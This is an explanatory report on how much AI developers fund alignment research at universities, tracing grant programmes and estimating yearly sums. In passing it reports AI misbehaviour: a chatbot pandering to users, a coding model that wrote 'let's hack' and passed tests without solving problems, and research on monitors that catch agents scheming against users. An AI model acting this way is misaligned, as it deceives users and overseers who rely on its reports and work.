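# Corporate funding of AI alignment research at universities and why it is scarce

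## Who pays, who receives, and what counts as alignment research

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including when the systems are very capable. Developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta that do their own research and development on AI models, employ teams for this work. Professors and doctoral students also do it at universities, where the costs include stipends, staff and computing time. Corporate funding of university alignment research is the share of these costs that developers pay. It has been small compared with what the same companies spend on their own teams, although commitments from 2026 are much larger than any earlier ones. How small depends on which research counts as alignment and whose money counts as a company's.

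### Alignment and the wider field of AI safety

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern behind alignment research to a time before the term, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who builds a purpose into a machine had better be certain it is the right one. Researchers have since defined alignment in many ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. In practice, most researchers work only on behaviour. Nobody yet knows what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any, so the agenda's working definition is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

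That wording is loose enough to make alignment funding hard to add up. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common usage in which an AI is aligned if it does what its users want, so aligning it means making it better at carrying out tasks. On that usage, a large part of ordinary product development is alignment research, and a company could count almost any work on following instructions. The clause about very capable systems is meant to narrow the term to research that bears on whether people can still get what they intend from systems much stronger than today's.

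If a developer trains a chatbot to give answers that users approve of, the chatbot may learn to pander to each user's opinions, which the developer never wanted. A research group that works out why this happens and how to train the model differently is doing alignment research. So is a group that studies a case described in the Singapore Consensus, in which an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems.

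AI safety research includes alignment as well as work on misuse, robustness, security and testing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes about the broadest definition available, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Casper and Mindermann limit themselves to technical work and sort it into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient to the failures that still occur.

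Much of the work on preventing AI misuse has nothing to do with alignment. For example, screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for someone who has had an AI model's help with a biological weapon to buy the materials, without changing the model. Misuse can even result from a model doing exactly what its user intends, as when an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, produces a fake nude image of a real person on request.

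Robustness is hard to classify as alignment research. A robust system keeps behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs that an attacker has designed to make it fail. Read literally, that definition makes robustness a part of alignment, since a chatbot that a user has talked out of its safeguards has departed from its developer's intentions. But a carmaker would want a camera system that can still read a defaced road sign even if AI never became very capable. The two also overlap in the field's history. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophers' concerns about advanced AI into a technical agenda of five problems, one of which was robustness to changed conditions, and alignment emerged from that agenda as one strand among several.

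A workable rule is to count robustness research as alignment when its funders or researchers present it as a way to keep very capable systems doing what people intend, and as safety otherwise. Research on fairness and algorithmic bias counts as safety. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that it belongs there but acknowledges that people in the field often treat it as marginal or leave it out. When a funder announces one sum for "AI safety" without a breakdown, that sum is the most that could have gone to alignment.

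### The forms that support takes

A developer can support a professor's work with an unrestricted gift, which is money for the university or the professor's group with no promised results. Universities usually take little overhead from gifts. Overhead, also called indirect costs, is the share of a grant or contract that a university takes for buildings and administration. The company can instead sign a sponsored research agreement, a contract to pay for a defined piece of work. The agreement sets out who owns the results, when the researchers may publish and how much overhead the university takes. The US National Science Foundation's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey FY 2023* makes a similar distinction between contracts and grants. The sponsor of a contract specifies the deliverables and gains rights to the results, while a university that receives a grant owes only periodic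 reports in exchange.

A PhD fellowship pays a student's stipend, and often tuition, for a fixed number of years, and it is tied more to the student than to the project.

Gifts, agreements and fellowships give a university cash. With in-kind support, the company instead provides computing time, credits for using its models, or its staff's time. This can be worth a great deal to a research group that would otherwise have to buy computing, but a professor cannot pay a student with model credits, and the company usually sets the credits' dollar value itself.

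Two other routes place an intermediary between the developer and the university. One is a pooled fund, where several donors contribute and a separate body chooses the grants. The other is a company-linked foundation, a charity whose wealth or control is tied to a developer. The main example of such a foundation is the OpenAI Foundation, which has begun making grants on a far larger scale than earlier programmes.

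### Whose money counts

The core case is cash that a developer gives a university through a gift, agreement or fellowship. In-kind support, pooled funds and company-linked foundations should each be counted separately. A single total would combine cash with computing credits, which can't be used to hire people, and would combine spending the company controls with spending that others decide on.

The National Science Foundation's survey already requires US universities to report research money from for-profit organisations in one row and money from a company's nonprofit foundation in another, alongside other charities. The same instruction remains in its *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*.

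The survey cannot supply the number because its form mentions artificial intelligence only as an example within computer and information sciences and does not mention alignment at all. Universities also enter gifts that donors have designated for research under "all other sources", and they enter research paid for out of unrestricted gifts as their own institutional spending. On the form, "unrestricted" has a stricter meaning than in the usage above, because the donor has not even tied the gift to research. A developer's gift to an alignment laboratory could therefore be missing from the business row. Any estimate has to start from companies' announcements and funders' grant pages instead.

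Funding announcements give the total value of awards, which universities may spend over three to five years, so annual spending can be much lower than the announced amount. Pooled funds also pay recipients outside universities, so only the university share belongs in a total for university funding.

A technology founder's personal gift should not count as corporate funding, though newspapers and even universities tend to blur the two because the founder's fortune came from a company the founder may still run. A company's managers have to justify what they spend to its owners, while a founder can give away a private fortune for any reason, so the gift is no evidence that the company thought the research worth paying for. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), for many years the largest grantmaker in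 AI safety. If his giving counted as corporate, Meta would rank among the leading sponsors of university alignment research because of grants it neither chose nor paid for.

### The first grants

University alignment research began with philanthropic money. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk was then chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, and did not help found OpenAI until that December.

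The institute set aside $6 million of the pledge for a first round of grants. About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications as a technical adviser. The institute capped overhead at 15%, and some applicants weren't sure whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities.

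*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that 37 teams received about $7 million. The exact total is uncertain. The annual report gives $7.1 million, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million, and the individual grants in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. Of that $6.7 million, about $5.76 million (86%) went to the 29 investigators whom the report lists at universities. The rest went to organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford that is not part of the University of Oxford.

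Some of the university money went to work outside alignment, even broadly defined. The largest single award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI strategy. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received $342,727 for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", which is clearly alignment research. Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160 for work on detecting failures and on robustness. Other grants paid for a study of human control over autonomous weapons ($136,918) and a meeting on AI and the future of work ($69,000).

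No company paid into the round. Open Philanthropy states that Musk's donation was the only source of funding besides its own, and the Future of Life Institute says that everything it spent in 2015 came from philanthropic donations. Kumar notes that research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind, had nonetheless signed the institute's open letter calling for such work. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) introduces Musk as the head of Tesla and SpaceX, which could suggest corporate funding, but neither company contributed to the £1 million grant it announces.

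Open Philanthropy soon became the larger funder. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, under Russell. The grant page lists Russell's other funding as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. It lists none from a company, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial money in the near future. In 2021 it recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

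Open Philanthropy's support for Percy Liang grew in the same way. It made a $25,000 planning grant in March 2017, then granted $1,337,600 over four years, or between $320,000 and $350,000 a year, for about a fifth of Liang's research time and three graduate students. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, describes terms close to those of an unrestricted gift. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but chose to leave the agenda open and discuss it with him every few months. Besides technical progress, it wanted to train younger researchers and establish AI safety as an academic field.

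Liang planned to begin with some subset of adversarial robustness, verification of machine learning systems, models that know when they are uncertain, and the use of ordinary language to specify goals. Only the last is clearly alignment research. But Liang thought the general principles were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy made the grant for "AI safety and alignment", so the whole grant counts under the rule for borderline work. Open Philanthropy renewed it in 2021 with $1.5 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. Its awards to Liang's group and the Berkeley centre total about $20.4 million.

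## The programmes through which companies have paid

Companies' main programmes for supporting alignment research at universities all began in October 2023 or later, more than eight years after the Future of Life Institute's first grants. Among the large ones, only OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants consisted mainly of cash for university research groups. The rest of the support has come through pooled funds, as computing time, or from the foundation that controls OpenAI.

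### Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

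Applicants did not need experience in alignment research, and OpenAI was keen to attract people new to the field. The company promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which was 18 February 2024 according to Northwestern University's *OpenAI* notice to its researchers.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI argued that this would stop working once models produced things people could not judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. It therefore asked for work on how a strong model generalises when its supervisor is weaker, on using AI to help people check the output of other AI systems, and on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). The list also included adversarial robustness and testing. Since OpenAI presented all of this as research on keeping superhuman systems aligned and safe, the whole programme counts as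 alignment under the rule for borderline work.

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, then called OpenAI, Inc. and now the OpenAI Foundation, paid at least part of the money. US charities have to disclose their larger grants, and the nonprofit's filing for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists 14 Superalignment grants worth $4,927,000. One grant of $250,000 went to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The other 13, worth $4,677,000 or 95% of the total, went to 12 academic institutions.

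| Institution | Superalignment grants in the 2024 filing |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
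| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

The average university grant was about $360,000, and none came near the $2 million maximum. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 41% of the university money. The grants to Cornell and Pennsylvania were exactly the size of a student fellowship, so each may have paid for one student.

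That leaves about $5 million of the announced $10 million. Some of it went abroad. The University of Oxford (2024) reported in November 2024 that engineering professor Philip Torr's group won a Fast Grant for interpretability research. But the nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to foreign organisations that year, so either someone else paid Oxford or the nonprofit paid in a different year.

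Schmidt may account for much of the rest. According to a comment under the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and OpenAI only advertised and administered the programme. The comment gives no source, but it is consistent with the filing, which shows $4.9 million of the $10 million. Schmidt's money may also have passed through the nonprofit, which took in $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023 and only $4,433 in 2024, and does not name its donors. If Schmidt was one of them, some of the $4.9 million was not OpenAI's money.

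The best-documented case of a developer paying universities for alignment research is ambiguous. OpenAI's alignment researchers designed the programme, but a charity made the recorded payments, and a private donor covered an unknown share. Under the distinctions drawn earlier, the $4,677,000 counts among grants from company-linked foundations.

Alignment grants to universities made up 61% of the $7,610,333 the nonprofit gave away in 2024. It also gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Most of the rest went to projects on economic opportunity, education and farming.

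OpenAI has since made a much larger commitment to universities for other purposes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* describes NextGenAI, a consortium whose 15 founding academic partners include Harvard, Oxford and MIT. OpenAI promised it $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. The money is for research that uses AI in any field, so it doesn't count as alignment funding. Although part of the $50 million is not cash, the commitment shows that OpenAI can make large agreements with universities when it wants to. The company's newer programme for outside safety research pays individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a five-month fellowship with a stipend and mentoring from OpenAI staff.

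### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, two months before the Fast Grants, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropic donors to create the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations among the philanthropic donors, but does not list how much each donor gave. The only company-linked contribution of known size is the $1 million in the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 filing.

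At first, the companies left the choice of projects to the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, which began the first round in April 2024 by inviting particular researchers to take part. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the round's subject as new ways to evaluate the most advanced models, including benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The fund published an update on its grants in November 2024 and, around the same time, invited proposals from anyone working on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, or synthetic content.

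The fund supports only projects that study deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. This suits a fund meant to improve tests of the products people are using, but it excludes much academic alignment research, such as proving results about how training shapes a model's goals, or deliberately training a small model to misbehave and studying the result. Unreleased models are also ineligible, although outside researchers would rarely have access to them.

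The second round shows the effect. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. Four were universities:

- The California Institute of Technology received money for a system that uses AI to detect a class of engineered biological threats.
- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.
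- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
- The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate the behaviour of groups of interacting language models.

Only the Toronto project is close to alignment. The Caltech, Morgan State and Illinois projects are mainly about misuse and security, so they are safety research rather than alignment research. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation outside academia, received funding for the clearest alignment project in the round, on monitors that can catch AI agents scheming against their users.

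The announcement does not give the size of each grant. If all 11 were equal, each was worth a little over $450,000, and the four universities received about $1.8 million, of which less than half a million went to work near alignment.

By the time of these awards, the fund had lost its manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the models that the fund pays to have tested, took over the fund directly. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. There cannot be much left, because the second round used about half of the original money and the first round had already drawn on the other half. The Forum has not announced further contributions from the companies.

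### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched a larger pooled fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It started with more than £15 million, and two of its first backers were companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The others included public bodies such as UK Research and Innovation and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and four other funders joined later. In early 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million.

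OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), which was 21% of the total and almost half of the new money. UK AISI's announcement gives no figures for Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft. A company can therefore appear on the list of backers for a contribution of any size, in cash or in kind.

According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI gave applicants six weeks to submit an expression of interest and planned to tell them a week later whether they had made the shortlist. More than 800 applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Each of these then worked with the institute's staff for about four weeks on a full proposal, including a budget and an account of how the research would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made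 the final assessment, and 60 projects won awards, about one in 13 of the applicants and about three in five of those shortlisted.

None of the companies chose which projects to fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its money let UK AISI fund more of the projects that reviewers had already approved, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. At the average award of about £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for roughly 12 of the 60 projects. Outside advisers do help guide the programme's research focus, and UK AISI lists among them Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and chairs the safety and security committee on OpenAI's board.

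Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from a researcher at the institute. The £27 million is not broken down into cash and computing.

Universities received a good share of the project's funding, which, unlike the AI Safety Fund's, pays for theory. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, both economists, are applying the study of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Among other things, they are studying what developers should let a system remember and what they should make it forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. They want its results to follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers can predict what kind of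 model training will produce and perhaps steer it towards an aligned one.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects at the same university. Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how a training process could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a group, including Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, that is studying what data AI agents would need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. All of this is alignment research, but Van Roy could not have applied to the AI Safety Fund with his project because it is purely mathematical.

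Not all the money went to universities. One of the three projects UK AISI gave as examples from the first round belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI's announcement doesn't break down the awards or the money by type of institution. Universities can therefore have received at most £27 million, about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, and companies provided only part of that.

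OpenAI was unusually direct about why it was paying outsiders. It said that developers are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing, but it thought they had no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted outsiders to explore theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's methods stop working as models improve. This is a good argument for funding universities in particular, and $7.5 million seems a modest sum in light of it.

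The project may also be a one-off. When UK AISI announced the 60 awards, it promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August it had changed the project's website to say that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants, but has not said whether companies will contribute to them.

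### NVIDIA's computing pledge

By headline value, NVIDIA has made the largest commitment to AI safety research outside companies that clearly includes universities. The company, which makes most of its money from the processors that AI developers use, pledged on 14 October 2026 to provide computing worth $50 million a year for five years, or $250 million in total, to research in the United Kingdom. The computing is for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running software or controlling a robot.

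Three universities will get a share. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford, develops AI that learns and adapts alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London, works on new open-source designs for AI systems. Imperial College London will use its share for safety engineering and robotics. NVIDIA has said only that together they will get "a proportion" of the total. Most of the total is for the wider British research community in AI safety and security, which could include other universities as well as nonprofits, companies and government bodies.

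NVIDIA has not said who will decide which researchers get computing time, or on what criteria. It will pay for the time through British cloud companies in its partner programme, but has yet to choose them or agree on terms. Those companies run NVIDIA's hardware, so at least some of the money will support NVIDIA's own customers. Some of the research will use NVIDIA's software for running agents securely.

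The $250 million is also NVIDIA's own valuation, and none of the pledge is cash. For a group whose experiments are limited by computing power, it could still be worth more than a grant from one of the other programmes, and it lasts longer than most of them.

How much of the pledge will go to alignment is unknown. NVIDIA lists secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats as its priorities. CNA, reporting the pledge, linked it to recent cases in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved in ways their developers had not wanted, which is an alignment problem. But research on preventing a hacker from taking over an agent falls mostly under security, and SOFAIR's work on new designs may have little to do with either alignment or security. Until NVIDIA and its partners allocate the computing, $250 million is the upper limit for alignment research of all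 kinds, and the universities' share is unknown.

### The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants

The nonprofit behind the Fast Grants became far richer when OpenAI restructured in the autumn of 2025. Observer reported that it received a 26% stake in the company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The nonprofit has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on what it calls AI resilience.

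In March 2026 Taylor, the chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. One of these was AI resilience. Taylor said its work on model safety included independent testing, stronger industry standards and "foundational research" on avoiding or detecting safety problems. Universities could clearly apply for money for that research.

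The first figure for the programme came in June. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had left the company's research staff to run it, wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, divided the programme into four areas:

1. Bio-resilience covers the prevention and detection of engineered pandemics, and defences against them.
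2. Cyber-resilience aims to protect critical systems, especially those whose operators cannot afford strong security.
3. AI model safety deals with whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with human intent.
4. The fourth area is the effect of AI on young people.

Alignment belongs in the third area, AI model safety, where Zaremba wrote of supporting "continued advances in alignment science". The money for that area must also pay for independent institutions that evaluate models and for public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely. Zaremba did not divide the $130 million among the four areas. AI model safety would get about $33 million if the split were equal, but we have no reason to assume that it is.

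Alignment may not be the Foundation's priority. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the Foundation now saw alignment as only one part of the problem. In an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Zaremba compared AI to earlier technologies, saying that "there is no way to align fire" and that people had to become resilient to its consequences instead. A programme built on that comparison could reasonably spend most of its money on vaccines, air filters and network security.

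Zaremba said that the Foundation would announce the grants soon. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation still linked to the June essay, which names no recipients, as its latest news on AI resilience. The Foundation has been more forthcoming about medicine. In September *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for nonprofits and universities to create and preserve scientific datasets, and described examples of the projects. The delay therefore doesn't reflect a general policy of secrecy, and some of the resilience grants may have taken longer to settle. But with no named recipients, none of the $130 million yet counts as money for alignment research at universities.

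The OpenAI Foundation's record for 2025 gives some reason for caution. It became one of the richest charities in the world that year, and news reports on its latest tax filing put its 2025 grants at about $41 million. It awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States in December, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, subject to rounding. The nonprofit had given universities $4.7 million for alignment research in 2024, so its support for them fell by roughly 90% or more.

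Spending has risen sharply since. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese report on the same filing from December 2026, says the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The sums announced for Alzheimer's disease ($100 million), economic research ($250 million), health data ($125 million), community groups ($50 million) and AI resilience ($130 million) add up to only about $655 million, so the resilience programme may have grown well beyond its June figure. If even 5% of $130 million went to university alignment groups, they would receive more than the nonprofit paid them in all of 2024.

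### Other developers and a single fellowship

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support at least one of the two pooled funds. There is little evidence that they or Meta run their own alignment grant programmes for universities. Campus Technology's April overview, *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), describes student researcher and fellowship schemes at Google and Google DeepMind, which place people on the company's research teams for several months. Some participants work on safety, though Google does not always label the schemes as safety programmes. Microsoft and Meta pay for outside research through academic partnerships, grants and residencies, often on "responsible AI and system reliability."

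Some of that money probably does pay for alignment research. A grant to make a language model more reliable could support the same experiments as one from the Alignment Project. But responsible AI usually also includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and the companies don't have to publish the figures in their accounts that would show how much goes to each. Counting these programmes in full would make the developers look like major sponsors of alignment research, but leaving them out would probably understate what they give.

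Much smaller companies sometimes pay for alignment research too. In October 2026 Mace AI, a security firm in Miami, gave the University of Virginia money to support one doctoral student for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (UVA School of Data Science, 2026) describes the payment as a gift. The student will work on interpretability and on understanding and evaluating AI agents in the laboratory of Chirag Agarwal, an assistant professor of data science.

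Mace AI is a small security firm that companies hire to attack their AI agents and find the weaknesses before a real hacker does, so it is not a developer in the sense used here. It has a commercial interest in knowing why an agent can be persuaded to exceed its permissions. Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, said the company was paying because it could not match the flow of ideas at a leading university. The school has not disclosed how much Mace is paying to fund one student. OpenAI's student fellowships were worth $150,000 for a year, and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI gave the University of Virginia a $200,000 grant in 2024, so Mace may be giving the university not much less than the nonprofit did.

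## How much money there is, and compared with what

Developers and OpenAI's nonprofit probably gave university alignment research about $2.5 million in cash in each of 2024 and 2025, and about $3.6 million in 2026. At the $150,000 a year that OpenAI set for its student fellowships, that would pay for 16 doctoral students in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The true amounts could be half as large or several times larger, because most of the programmes mix company money with money from other sources and the funders rarely publish the split.

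### The yearly estimate

The estimate for each programme is the announced or recorded sum, minus any money that came from philanthropists or governments, went to recipients outside universities, or paid for safety research other than alignment.

| Programme | Starting sum | Share from developers or OpenAI's nonprofit | Share to universities | Share on alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
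| OpenAI nonprofit's 2023 grant to Duke | $0.33M | 100% | 100% | 100% (guess) | $0.33M |
| Superalignment Fast Grants in the 2024 filing | $4.93M | 100% (guess) | 95% | 100% | $4.68M |
| AI Safety Fund | $10M | 40% (guess) | 36% (guess) | 25% (guess) | $0.36M |
| Alignment Project | $36.2M | 28% (partly a guess) | 70% (guess) | 100% | $7.0M |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | $130M | 100% | unknown | unknown | $0 until it names recipients |

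For the first row, OpenAI's nonprofit reported about $2.64 million in grants of all kinds for 2023. Kindora's directory page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists the recipients. Duke University received $333,333 for research on "AI morality", and four other universities received a total of $438,000 for projects with labels such as "Democratic AI Inputs". The central figure leaves out those four universities' projects, but they belong in the estimate if alignment includes working out whose intentions an AI system should follow.

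For the Fast Grants, the estimate treats all the recorded money as OpenAI's, although Eric Schmidt may have supplied half of it or more.

The estimate for the AI Safety Fund involves the most guesswork. If Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each matched the $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit, the four companies supplied about 40% of the fund. The estimate also assumes that the whole fund was divided like its second round, in which four of 11 awards went to universities and one of those four was close to alignment. The first round may have been divided quite differently.

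OpenAI's $7.5 million is the only company contribution to the Alignment Project whose amount is known. The estimate adds a guess of $2.5 million for Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft combined. The university share of 70% is also a guess, based on little more than the fact that two of the three projects UK AISI chose to describe are at universities. Some of the project's £27 million may be cloud computing rather than cash, which would make the estimate too high.

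Dividing the awards among years also requires guesses. The table below assumes that universities spend the Fast Grants evenly over 2024 and 2025, the AI Safety Fund's money over 2024 to 2026, and the Alignment Project's over 2026 and 2027.

| Cash for university alignment research ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from a developer | none found | none found | none found | none found |
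| From OpenAI's nonprofit | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Developers' share of pooled funds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Central estimate | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Low estimate | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| High estimate | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 12.8 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The low estimate assumes that Schmidt paid for half of the recorded Fast Grants, that OpenAI was the only company to put cash into the Alignment Project, and that universities got only half of that cash. It excludes the AI Safety Fund.

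The high estimate assumes that Schmidt paid for only a quarter of the $10 million in Fast Grants. It assumes that companies supplied 80% of the AI Safety Fund and that all of the fund's university awards were for alignment. It also assumes that companies supplied $15 million of the Alignment Project and that universities received 85% of the project's money. For 2026 it adds $5.4 million from the OpenAI Foundation, assuming that a quarter of the $130 million went to model safety, a third of that quarter went to alignment science, and universities received all of that third over two years.

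Over the four years, the central estimate comes to about $9 million, with a range of $4 million to $23 million.

The first row of the yearly table shows no documented example from 2023 to 2026, with a published amount, of a developer giving cash directly to a university for alignment research. All the money in the estimate passed through a charity or a pooled fund. Direct gifts very likely exist, since companies often support individual professors without announcing it. If five developers each made ten unannounced gifts of $100,000 a year, the 2025 figure would triple.

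### Computing and credits

Before NVIDIA's pledge, the computing that companies gave to university alignment groups was probably worth little. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use its models, and Anthropic usually gives the same amount to people working on safety and alignment. Even if 500 university researchers a year received $1,000 from each company, the credits would total $1 million a year.

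NVIDIA's pledge of $50 million a year in computing would change this from 2027 onwards, but it came too late to have much effect on 2026. If just a tenth of that computing reached university groups working on alignment, it would be worth $5 million a year, more than the central estimate for all the cash in 2026.

### Why there is no official figure

Company accounts do not separate out payments to universities, let alone how much of that money went to alignment research. OpenAI features prominently in any estimate partly because the nonprofit that controls it has to file public tax returns. Google or Microsoft could have given as much without leaving a comparable record.

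Even OpenAI's tax filings show only a small part of what it does. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million after it set up its for-profit business in 2019. OpenAI as a whole was growing, but the spending had moved to a company that does not publish these filings. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University quoted by WTOP, cautioned that the tax forms were poorly suited to capturing OpenAI's activities.

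People who compile the data can also introduce errors. Kindora's directory dates the Superalignment grants to 2025, but the grants it lists for that year add up to exactly the total that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024. Anyone relying on the directory would conclude that the nonprofit gave universities $4.7 million for alignment research in 2025, when it gave them almost nothing.

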